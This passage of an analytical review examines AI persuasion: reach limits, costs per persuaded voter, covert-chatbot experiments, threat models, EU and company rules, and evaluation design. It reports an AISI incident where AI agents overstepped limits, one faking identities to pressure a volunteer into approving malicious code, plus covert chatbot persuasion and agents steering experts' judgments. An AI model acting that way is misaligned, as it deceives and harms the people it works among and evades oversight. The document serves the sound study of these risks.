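The choice of persuasion strategy matters much less. If 2% of the people offered a conversation accept, the least effective of the eight strategies in that experiment would bring in 3,240 signatures and the most effective 4,740. Even if everyone who accepted signed, the total would be only 20,000.

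*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Conversations are at a particular disadvantage in reach because they need the other person's cooperation. Hackenburg and colleagues found them 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message written by the same model. Conversations would therefore change more minds in total only if the number of people who took part was at least about two thirds of the number who would read the message.

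The available figures suggest that 2% is on the high side. A partner at Vector Political, which runs AI text conversations for campaigns, told NPR that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and just over 10,000 replied. *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, by the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026), cites another campaign in which 1.7% replied. Many of these people will have sent only a line or two, far less than they would in a seven-minute conversation.

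A more persuasive model would not necessarily raise these rates. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person almost always writes the first text and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. Most recipients never answer, so they never talk to the AI. The AI also has enough capacity, since these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

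It is less clear how the 19.7 points would change among people who chose to reply. They may care more about the cause than paid participants do, and in the petition experiments the AI increased signing mainly among existing supporters. But keen supporters might have signed without a conversation. The campaign would collect more than 3,940 signatures in total, because some of the 20,000 would have signed if they had only been asked.

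### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a price. They borrowed from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that a voter must first *receive* a message and can only then *accept* it, and calculated

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

To measure the cost of reaching people, the researchers advertised on Meta, which owns Facebook. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Including about five cents per conversation to run the model, the total was $3.68 per conversation. The researchers then ran a version that offered people $1 to talk, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific.

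| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The 5 points are the effect that remained after five weeks in an experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy did about as well as the chatbot. But participants had to watch the video, whereas people on YouTube can look away, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which cuts the video's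 effect to 0.05 points. They assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

These assumptions decide which method looks cheaper. With the median answer of 14%, a voter persuaded by video would cost about $7, far less than one persuaded by a chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and call the calculation a bounding exercise. They had some reason to choose a low figure, because field experiments had found that campaign contact has almost no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. Still, the published comparison, which Simon and others have repeated, is weak evidence that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply. It also estimates the cost of changing an attitude, since a "persuaded voter" here is somebody who supports a tuition policy five weeks later, and nobody recorded a vote.

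The recruitment figures are more informative than the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. If the chatbot persuades 5% of those, it persuades about four of every 10,000 people who see the advertisement. On the researchers' assumptions, the YouTube video persuades five in 10,000. The chatbot holds people's attention better, but so few agree to talk to it that this advantage disappears. Prolific is cheaper, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so even persuading 5% of all of them would yield only about 5,500 voters.

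Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not make more people click on the advertisement to talk to it.

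### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A chatbot that people already use has no need to recruit them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a chatbot could do with its access. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions in a preregistered field experiment that lasted eight weeks:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
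- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

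The experiment is strong evidence that having someone's attention is different from having it on the relevant subject. The covert chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, and most people probably ask a chatbot about other things. The result does not show whether the covert arguments were weak or just rare.

Timing may explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while any effect of a covert argument in the second week had six weeks to fade. If the open conversation's effect faded as it did with GPT-4o, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect.

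If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 1,050 people, and 0.034 is probably too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Research on repeated persuasion generally has this problem. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last for up to a week, but that detecting a build-up over several doses would take an unrealistic number of participants.

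An effect of 1 point could matter if it is real, because a covert persuader doesn't need people to agree to a conversation about the topic. Suppose a persuader wants to change a view held by a million people. If they all use a chatbot the persuader controls, a shift of 1 percentage point is 10,000 people. If the persuader has to invite them to an open conversation and 2% accept, a shift of 21 points is 4,200 people. Few persuaders other than chatbot companies control a popular chatbot.

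The experiment still measured an attitude, and the chatbot argued only against people's existing views, so the results could not show whether an assistant can get people to act on views they already hold.

### Looking for AI persuasion in elections

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The influence operations that OpenAI has caught using ChatGPT have also achieved little. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

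Most of this evidence concerns reach. The failure of AI-generated advertisements is weak evidence about conversations, and a post that nobody reads provides no evidence about the quality of its argument. Election results are also too imprecise to reveal small effects. If chatbots held conversations with 1% of voters and moved their choices by 5 percentage points, the overall result would shift by 0.05 points, which nobody could detect using polls that missed by four. The laboratory results are therefore compatible with the uneventful midterms. Tadepalli is probably right that AI conversations have not yet swung elections, but this doesn't show that they fail to persuade the people who have them.

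Simon also emphasises attention, calling persuasiveness the easy part, and expects such bottlenecks to limit AI for the foreseeable future. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, is less certain. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. AI's visible effects in the world seem to Linch too small for anything higher, and Linch gives this impression more weight than the experiments, while stressing how hard it is to know.

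The same article describes a case that suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, posting comments written by GPT-4o. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than 98% of human users. Nobody paid the readers or told them they were talking to an AI. But people post on that forum to have their opinions challenged, so they offered the attention and openness that a campaign has trouble getting. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor.

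A lack of visible effects would be stronger evidence that none exist if people were measuring them. NPR found it difficult to establish how many campaigns text voters with AI, and companies that sell the service said their clients preferred not to go public. The reply rates above are counts with no control group, so they can't show whether anyone voted differently. OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught, which may be the clumsier ones.

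Assistants and companion chatbots may also avoid the problem of attention, because people already choose to spend time with them. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and become attached. The eight-week experiment counts against this for political views, but people may defer far more when they have asked for help with a task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent to help them study a policy and recommend whether to continue it. The analysts had to choose between defensible methods at four points, and a coin flip determined which method the agent favoured each time. They chose the agent's favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

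The analysts were making real decisions about how to do a piece of work, but they may have gone along with the agent without being persuaded. They probably cared less about the choice of method than voters care about politics. When the researchers randomised the agent's preference on the final recommendation, the effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant. So assistants can strongly influence decisions when users have no firm view, but there is much less evidence that they can overturn firm views.

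Mobilisation needs to reach far fewer people than persuasion does, because a campaign that wants action can also approach its own supporters, who are more likely to reply and closer to acting. If 20% of 50,000 supporters on a mailing list agree to talk, an effect of 19.7 points produces 1,970 signatures, half as many as the million strangers did. (The 20% is again only an illustration.)

Changing behaviour may not require a conversation, though. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw sent inactive voters a single text asking them to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of those who were sent the text updated it, compared with 4% of those who weren't. That is one extra person for every 100 texted, including those who ignored the message. For an AI conversation to produce one extra petition signature per 100 people approached, about 5% of them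 would have to complete it. That is several times the share who have replied in most campaigns that used AI conversations.

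## Which threats need a changed belief, and which need only an action?

A *threat model* describes how something could go wrong, including who acts, what steps they take, and what harm results. For example, a fraudster has a chatbot pose as a bank, a customer believes it and moves their savings, and the fraudster disappears with the money. "AI could manipulate people" leaves out all of these details. Spelling them out shows what the AI would have to get a person to do, which differs a great deal between threats. Evaluators who measure only how far a chatbot shifts opinions can therefore overestimate one danger and miss another.

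Fraud requires an action, since a bank customer who believes the fraudster but never moves the money has lost nothing. A riot also requires action, but it doesn't require a change of opinion. It does the same damage whether the rioters acquired their grievance last week or have held it for years. If a whole country comes to believe something false about its own history, many people would call that a harm even if nobody ever acts on it.

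Almost every deliberate act depends on some belief, so hardly any threat needs only an action. The practical question is whether an evaluator would think to measure that belief. In the table, "belief score" means the average shift in people's ratings of an issue, as measured in the standard persuasion experiment.

| Threat | What people have to do | What they have to believe | Belief score compared with the danger |
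|---|---|---|---|
| Swaying votes | Turn out and choose differently | That another candidate is better | Overstates persuasion, misses turnout |
| Fraud and social engineering | Hand over money or access once | That the request may be genuine | Understates |
| Mobilising or radicalising sympathisers | Act on a view they already hold | Often nothing new | Understates |
| Harmful health or money decisions | Start, stop or buy something | That the choice will help them | Overstates if the harmful choice takes effort, may understate if it doesn't |
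| An AI seeking help or swaying an expert | Approve something or go along with it | Perhaps only that the request is reasonable | Understates |
| Erosion of shared knowledge | Nothing | Something false | Close, if the test separates true from false |

### Swaying an election

A persuader can change an election result by changing whom people vote for or whether they vote. Someone who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. A supporter who votes instead of staying home changes it by one, and so does an opponent who stays home instead of voting.

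Suppose a chatbot talks to 10,000 people, 3% of them switch from the rival candidate to the chatbot's, and 60% of those who switch vote. That moves 180 votes from one candidate to the other, which changes the gap between them by 360. Another chatbot talks to 10,000 people who already support its candidate and raises their turnout by 4 percentage points, which changes the gap by 400. An experiment that recorded only preferences would make the first chatbot look dangerous and the second harmless.

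Belief scores probably overstate the danger that AI will change whom people vote for. On a 0-to-100 scale of preference between two candidates, someone who moves from 20 to 35 has moved a long way but will still vote for the same person. To affect the vote, the change also has to last until election day, and the effects of early campaign contact did not last that long.

Turnout can change without any change in political opinion, as it did when Michigan voters received letters listing their neighbours' voting records. A chatbot could also lower turnout by telling people that they are not registered or that the polls close at six. This would change their beliefs, but about facts too narrow for a survey on candidates and policies to cover.

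### Fraud and the single request

A fraudster needs to create only one false belief, about who is asking. People already believe that they should help a relative in trouble and act quickly if their account is under attack, so the victim acts on what they already think about banks, employers or grandchildren. An experiment on attitudes to immigration or housing policy gives very little evidence about whether a model can convince someone of a false identity.

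Even a test that asked people who they thought had sent a message could miss some victims. Suppose an employee receives an urgent request for a list of customers, apparently from their manager, and thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is genuine. Ignoring a genuine request would cause trouble they would pay £500 to avoid. Sending the list takes five minutes, and the employee has not thought about what a criminal would do with it. In the decision model, the expected benefit of complying is 0.3 × £500 = £150, which far outweighs five minutes of work. So they send the list even though they believe the request is probably fake.

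Measuring belief can also overstate the danger, because some protections work even when the victim is fully deceived. For example, a bank that delays unusual transfers may prevent the customer from losing money. But a policy-persuasion score doesn't measure whether people believe a false identity or transfer money, so a model could score poorly and still be useful to a fraudster. Trials with simulated phishing emails come closer to measuring the risk of fraud because they record an action, though only a click.

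### Mobilising people who already agree

When the danger is that sympathisers will act, their answers on a questionnaire may barely change. In the petition experiments, the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause.

Radicalisation has two parts. A person may come to sympathise with a violent movement, and a sympathiser may come to commit violence. The standard experiment, which scores belief, could detect the first if researchers could ethically run it. It would be nearly useless for the second, because sympathisers vastly outnumber the people who attack anyone, as they did in the Pizzagate case.

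The petition results are weak evidence about violence. Signing carried no risk, whereas an attacker could be imprisoned or killed, so we can't use a 20-point rise in signatures to predict the size of any rise in violence. But a violent movement needs very few recruits, so even a tiny effect could be serious.

### Effects too rare to see

Suppose that talking to a chatbot leads one person in 10,000 to do something dangerous that they would not otherwise have done. If ten million people talk to the chatbot, 1,000 of them will do it. In an experiment where 5,000 people talked to the chatbot, the expected number of extra dangerous acts would be 0.5, and there would be a 61% chance of none.

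An experiment in which nobody acts still gives an upper limit on the danger. If each person has a probability *p* of acting, the probability that none of *n* people acts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no acts:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 5,000 people, this is 6 in 10,000. So an experiment in which none of them did anything dangerous would be compatible with as many as 6,000 dangerous acts among ten million users.

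Average ratings are no better at revealing such effects. If one person in 10,000 moves the full length of a 100-point scale and nobody else moves, the average rises by 0.01 points. A small average shift could also have a large effect on rare behaviour. Suppose that willingness to commit some extreme act follows a bell curve, and only people more than four standard deviations above the current average commit it, which is 32 people in a million. If a chatbot raises everyone's willingness by 0.15 standard deviations, the number nearly doubles to 59 in a million, or about 270 more people in a population of ten million.

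This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Willingness may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, and a chatbot may influence extreme people less than ordinary ones, or not at all.

The rare-action argument also has a more general weakness: it applies equally well to films, novels and conversations with friends. It shows that an experiment with no visible effect cannot rule out many harmful acts in a large population, but it gives no reason to think that those acts are happening. A chatbot might also talk one person in 10,000 out of something dangerous, and an experiment would miss that too. Anyone who claims that the danger is real needs other evidence, such as records of ordinary use.

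Anthropic has published an analysis of this kind, which treats three things as separate harms: interfering with people's ability to form accurate beliefs, to make their own value judgements, and to act in line with their values. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the researchers examined 1.5 million anonymised conversations with Claude. They found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in about one in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations) and signs of distorted action in about one in 6,000 (roughly 250). At the same rates, a paid experiment with 500 conversations would on average contain less than one of either. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with signs of distorted beliefs and 17,000 with signs of distorted action each day.

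These are rates per conversation, and one troubled person may account for many conversations. The study had no control group, so we don't know what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Distorted beliefs may also lead to action more often than the gap between the two rates suggests, because people usually act after the conversation has ended, when the researchers could not observe them.

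### Health and money

Decisions about health and money usually depend on a relevant belief. People rarely take a supplement they think is useless or buy shares they expect to fall. They also often ask a chatbot for advice because they have a decision to make, and the field experiments suggest that a new belief influences behaviour most at that point. A belief score is therefore more informative here than for fraud, provided that the question is about the decision itself, such as "Should I stop taking this medicine?", rather than medicine in general.

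The score can be more or less misleading depending on how much effort the harmful choice takes. Suppose a chatbot convinces one patient that an expensive supplement will cure them and another that they no longer need their blood-pressure tablets. The first patient has to find the supplement, order it and pay for it, and may never do so. The second only has to stop collecting a prescription. The same change in belief could therefore do much more harm in the second case, and an evaluator who assumed that behaviour would change less than belief, as it usually does, would underestimate that harm.

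The size of a shift also doesn't show whether it is harmful. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation causes a harmful outcome only if it changes what someone believes or does in a way that is against their interests. In their finance experiments, the AI promoted either a safe fund or a risky one. Moving towards the risky fund might be sensible for a 25-year-old saving for retirement and disastrous for someone who needs the money next month, but both moves would add the same amount to the score. An evaluation of harmful financial advice would have to record the person's circumstances and whether the choice suited them.

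### When an AI needs somebody's cooperation

An AI system may also influence people while pursuing a task, even if nobody told it to persuade them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that this had happened in one of its own tests. It had given AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer who maintained a public software project to approve malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

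AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test, and in some runs its wording of the task misled the agent into thinking it could not succeed within the rules. AISI also could not say how far the agents understood that the people were real, so the incident does not show how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. But it is a clear example of a threat that depends on one person's action. The agent needed a reviewer to click "approve", and the reviewer might do that because they believed the code was safe or because they were tired of the messages.

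For a threat like this, the average person's response can be a poor guide to the risk, because the attacker may need only one approval. Suppose that one reviewer in 100 would approve the code and that an agent approaches 100 of them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Yet a persuasion experiment would record an effect of only 1 percentage point, which looks negligible and would usually be too small to win an election.

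An AI's influence on experts can be much less visible. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. The article is based on the study in which 50 analysts chose their agent's favoured method 86% of the time. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the analysts assessed an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to decide, for example, whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The agent made an honest case for whichever option it favoured.

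The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was modest and uncertain, but it may have had more influence through the steps leading up to it. Using only the agent's leanings on methods, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but the mechanism makes sense because different methods give different estimates of whether the programme works. An evaluation that tested only whether an agent can argue an expert into a conclusion could miss an agent that gets the same result by suggesting how to do the analysis.

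Asking the analysts afterwards would have revealed little about the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. For someone who relies on the recommendation, it hardly matters whether the analysts were convinced or simply went along.

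One result comes closer to separating action from belief. When the agent favoured a policy, analysts were an estimated 23 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate of the programme's effect, but this was not statistically significant. The agent did change positions that analysts had already taken on the methods, making a switch 53 percentage points more likely. Changing an existing position goes a little further than supplying one where analysts had none, though a preference between two reasonable ways of measuring a harvest is not a deeply held view.

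### When the false belief is itself the harm

There is a good case that leaving people with false beliefs harms them whether or not they act on those beliefs. That would make the discussion so far too narrow, because it has considered beliefs only for their effect on what people do.

One reason to care about belief change in itself is that most people would not want to spend their lives deceived about their marriage, their country or their health, even if the deception never affected their decisions. Akbulut and colleagues make a related distinction between *outcome harm*, which depends on what happens to a person, and *process harm*, which they say manipulation always causes because it undermines the person's ability to think for themselves. In this view, a chatbot that tries to frighten someone out of thinking clearly wrongs them even if they ignore it.

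Another reason to measure beliefs is that they can affect decisions people haven't had to make yet. Someone who comes to believe that a vaccine is worthless may have no reason to act on that belief until an outbreak several years later, so an experiment that recorded only behaviour on the day of the conversation would find nothing. Societies also make many decisions through public debate, which works badly if people don't agree on basic facts. No single act shows when the debate has gone wrong, so an evaluator who insisted on a behavioural outcome would have nothing to measure.

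False information can also make people less willing to believe or act on what is true. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) cite research that found people who felt misinformed during the COVID-19 pandemic were less likely to follow official guidance. They also examined 112 false or misleading claims that AI had, or may have, helped to create, all checked by the charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 94 of these claims gave a substantially false impression, and so gave the public another reason to distrust what it sees.

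In the same study, the researchers judged that 46 of the 112 claims had real potential to contribute to a particular harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to someone's health, and that the other 66 had little or none.

| Why a claim had little or no potential for specific harm | Claims |
|---|---|
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| The topic was inconsequential | 19 |
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
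| Those who believed it lacked the means or the motive to act | 6 |

Researchers judged that a lack of belief prevented harm four times as often as a lack of action in this sample. This supports measuring belief, because a claim that convinces hardly anyone can usually be set aside without tracking anyone's behaviour. But the researchers were judging what could have happened, and nobody observed what the audiences did. Fact-checkers also choose claims that seem worth checking, and they confirmed with certainty that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112.

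The main doubt about treating false belief as a harm in itself is whether the beliefs measured in persuasion experiments are firm enough to count. Some survey answers only express loyalty, others state beliefs that people never use, and shifts in attitude tend to fade. Unless something renews it, a false belief that soon fades does less damage to shared knowledge than one that lasts. The eight-week experiment with a covert persuader found little sign that effects accumulated, though it measured political attitudes, not factual beliefs.

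Even for this threat, most existing experiments measure the wrong thing, because they record support for policies, which cannot be true or false. A belief score also does not distinguish an AI that moves people ten points towards the truth from one that moves them ten points away. Experiments on conspiracy theories and economic misconceptions are much more relevant, because researchers can count movement away from the evidence as harm and movement towards it as a benefit.

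Shared knowledge could also suffer without anyone believing anything false. In the study of experts, coin flips decided which way each agent leaned, but copies of one commercial model might all lean the same way. If ten analysts choose independently between two equally good methods, the chance that all ten choose the same one is about 0.2%. If each has an 86% chance of following the same agent's preference, that chance rises to 22%. A reader who saw ten separate analysts agree would take this as good evidence that the method was right, but the agreement would mostly reflect one model's preference. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry about this kind of influence on science and policy, including AI safety research.

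### How laws and companies define the harm

Lawmakers and AI companies have also had to decide whether the harm lies in what people believe or in what they do. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, and the EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice (2025) for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, but in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework.

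| Rule | What the AI has to change | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Behaviour, by impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Significant harm to a person or group, actual or reasonably likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Behaviour, by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Significant harm to a person, actual or reasonably likely |
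| EU Code of Practice | Behaviour or beliefs, among large populations or important decision-makers | Harm on the scale of a society |
| Google's framework | Beliefs and behaviour, in high-stakes contexts | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI's framework | No category for persuasion since April 2025 | – |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the bans in its two points on manipulation unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

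Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort behaviour, or do distort it, by weakening people's ability to make an informed decision. People must also take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken", and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely to follow. Point (b) has no condition about informed decisions, so it is easier to apply to a system that exploits, for example, older people in debt.

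A chatbot that tricks someone into giving away their savings fits this definition well. The erosion of shared knowledge is a poor fit, because many people can be misinformed without taking any particular decision. An AI that mobilises people with accurate facts and an open request falls outside point (a), since it uses no manipulative technique, even if those people then do something harmful. Deceiving someone into changing their vote in an election is harder to classify, because it clearly distorts a decision, but it is less clear who has suffered significant harm.

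An experiment with a control group tests the condition that people would not otherwise have taken the decision. It can show that a system caused 5% more people to invest in something, but not which investors would have done so anyway. This matters little to a regulator judging a whole system, but a great deal to an individual victim who has to prove what caused their loss.

Researchers also cannot ethically test for the harm that Article 5 describes, because they would have to cause it. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason for measuring much smaller outcomes, such as giving up part of a bonus. They add that harms too small to be significant for one person may be serious when added up across a society. They also count manipulation attempts, because a model's own behaviour is the only thing developers can observe reliably before release. In their experiments, however, these counts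 did not predict well the kind of outcome that Article 5 covers.

The Code of Practice is broader because it covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. It also concerns *systemic risk*, which the AI Act defines partly by effects on public health, public security or society as a whole. The Code could therefore cover the erosion of shared knowledge, but it would not cover a single fraud. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless say that both the Code and the Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

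Google introduced its threshold in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change. If a model must change both beliefs and behaviour, one that got thousands of sympathisers to act without changing their opinions would not reach the threshold, and neither would one that spread false beliefs nobody acted on. Google may not intend so strict a reading, but evaluators need to know whether a large effect on behaviour alone should raise an alarm.

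The threshold also covers only misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. An agent that deceived people on its own initiative, as in the AISI incident, would come under the part of Google's framework that deals with models escaping human control. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for harms that are significant but not severe. This tier has a level for chemical and biological weapons and one for loss of control, but none for manipulation.

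Google recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This is reasonable for a gradual loss of shared knowledge or an election campaign that lasts for months, but less convincing for fraud, where the victim may lose the money before anyone else knows about the conversation.

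When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This approach makes some sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses a model and how many people they reach, because a test before release can measure neither. It suits election campaigns and organised fraud, where there is a misuser to find. It is much less suited to the influence seen in the study of experts, because the analysts were using the agent for its intended purpose and the agent made an honest case. Those two features would also keep that kind of influence outside Article 5(1)(a) and Google's threshold.

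## How should an evaluation measure action?

Each threat depends on a different act, so an evaluator has to choose which act to measure before designing the rest of the experiment. The questions, comparison groups and sample size all depend on that choice. Some compromise is unavoidable, because researchers must not cause the acts that matter most.

### From the threat to a safe act

An evaluator can start by completing the sentence "This does harm when ...". The completion needs to describe a specific act, such as "a customer moves savings into a fund that costs more and earns no more", because "somebody trusts the chatbot too much" is too vague to test. The evaluator can then look for a safe act that resembles the harmful one in cost, privacy, reversibility and timing.

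Actions differ in how much effort and money they require. People may also do things anonymously that they would not do under their own name. The British petition experiments asked for a name and email address, while Google DeepMind's petitions were anonymous, so they tested slightly different acts. People may agree more readily to something they think they can undo, such as joining a fund they could leave next month. The time between persuasion and action also varies, from a transfer that a fraudster wants before the conversation ends to a vote that a campaign has to wait for until election day.

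| Harmful act | Possible safe act | Main difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moving savings into a worse fund | Choosing where a £10 bonus goes | The amount of money |
| Giving a fraudster a security code | Passing on a dummy code that the study told people to keep private | The code protects nothing they own |
| Staying at home on election day | Not voting in a ballot on which charity receives £1,000 | Weaker sense of duty, no trip to a polling station |
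| Approving malicious code | Approving a harmless change that breaks a project's rules | Reviewers may take less care in a study |

### What to record, and in what order

The experiment should record belief, intention and action in the same people. If an AI changes what people do, the other two measures help to show how. For example, a clear price label might correct a customer who wrongly thinks the expensive fund is cheaper, but a customer who knows the price and chooses that fund anyway needs some other protection. Under the compatibility principle, the questions should be about the act itself ("Which of these funds would leave you with more money?") rather than a general topic such as investing.

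An evaluation should ask about belief before it measures action, because acting can change what people say they believe. But the question may itself change the act. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and found that asking people to state their intentions or predict their behaviour raised the behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable acts. A later meta-analysis of health studies, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found smaller effects of 0.14 among students and 0.05 among everyone else. If 20% of people would do an act anyway, an effect of 0.05 raises that share by about 2 percentage points, and an effect of 0.24 raises it by nearly 10.

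When researchers ask everyone the same questions, most of the questions' effect on behaviour cancels out in the comparison between groups. It does not cancel out if the questions affect people differently after they have talked to a persuader. For example, someone who has told a chatbot that they support a cause, and then repeats it on a questionnaire, may feel more obliged to sign a petition. Researchers can check for this by sending a random half of each group straight to the petition without asking them anything. They can also ask about prior views several days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

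### What each control group shows

The choice of control group determines what the result means. In a made-up example, 35% of people give to a charity after talking with an AI.

| Control group | Share who give | AI's effect | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an AI about something unrelated | 20% | +15 pp | Everything the conversation does, including raising the subject |
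| One-line written request | 28% | +7 pp | What the AI adds to a simple request |
| Leaflet with the same arguments | 30% | +5 pp | What conversation adds to reading |
| Chat with a human fundraiser | 32% | +3 pp | What the AI adds to existing methods |

All four effects are correct. A campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot would want the first, while the last is more useful to a regulator asking whether AI makes charity appeals more effective than they already are. With the first control alone, researchers cannot separate persuasion from the effect of being asked, which is a weakness of the petition experiments.

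A strong control can also make an AI look weaker than it is. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people who talked with the AI that was not told to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the flip cards. Every group received arguments, so the experiment could not measure how much either the AI or the cards changed people's views, and the result does not show that the conversation weakened anyone's view. Because results depend on the control, developers should use the same control when comparing this year's model with last year's.

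### Prior supporters and later chances to act

The average effect can hide a large effect on one group, for example if an AI moved only people who already agreed. Evaluators should therefore measure support before the conversation and plan in advance how to compare people with different levels of support. Using the whole scale is better than dividing people at a cut-off, which groups mild supporters with opponents. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* split people at a rating of 5 in its first experiment and used the whole scale in its second.

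Comparing effects between subgroups takes many more people than estimating the overall effect. If half the sample are supporters, the estimated difference between the effects on the two halves has twice the standard error of the estimated overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times the sample.

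Some weeks later, the researchers should give both groups a new chance to act and check whether anyone has reversed the first act, for instance by cancelling a donation. A follow-up that only repeats the questionnaire shows whether the belief has lasted, but not whether people would still act on it.

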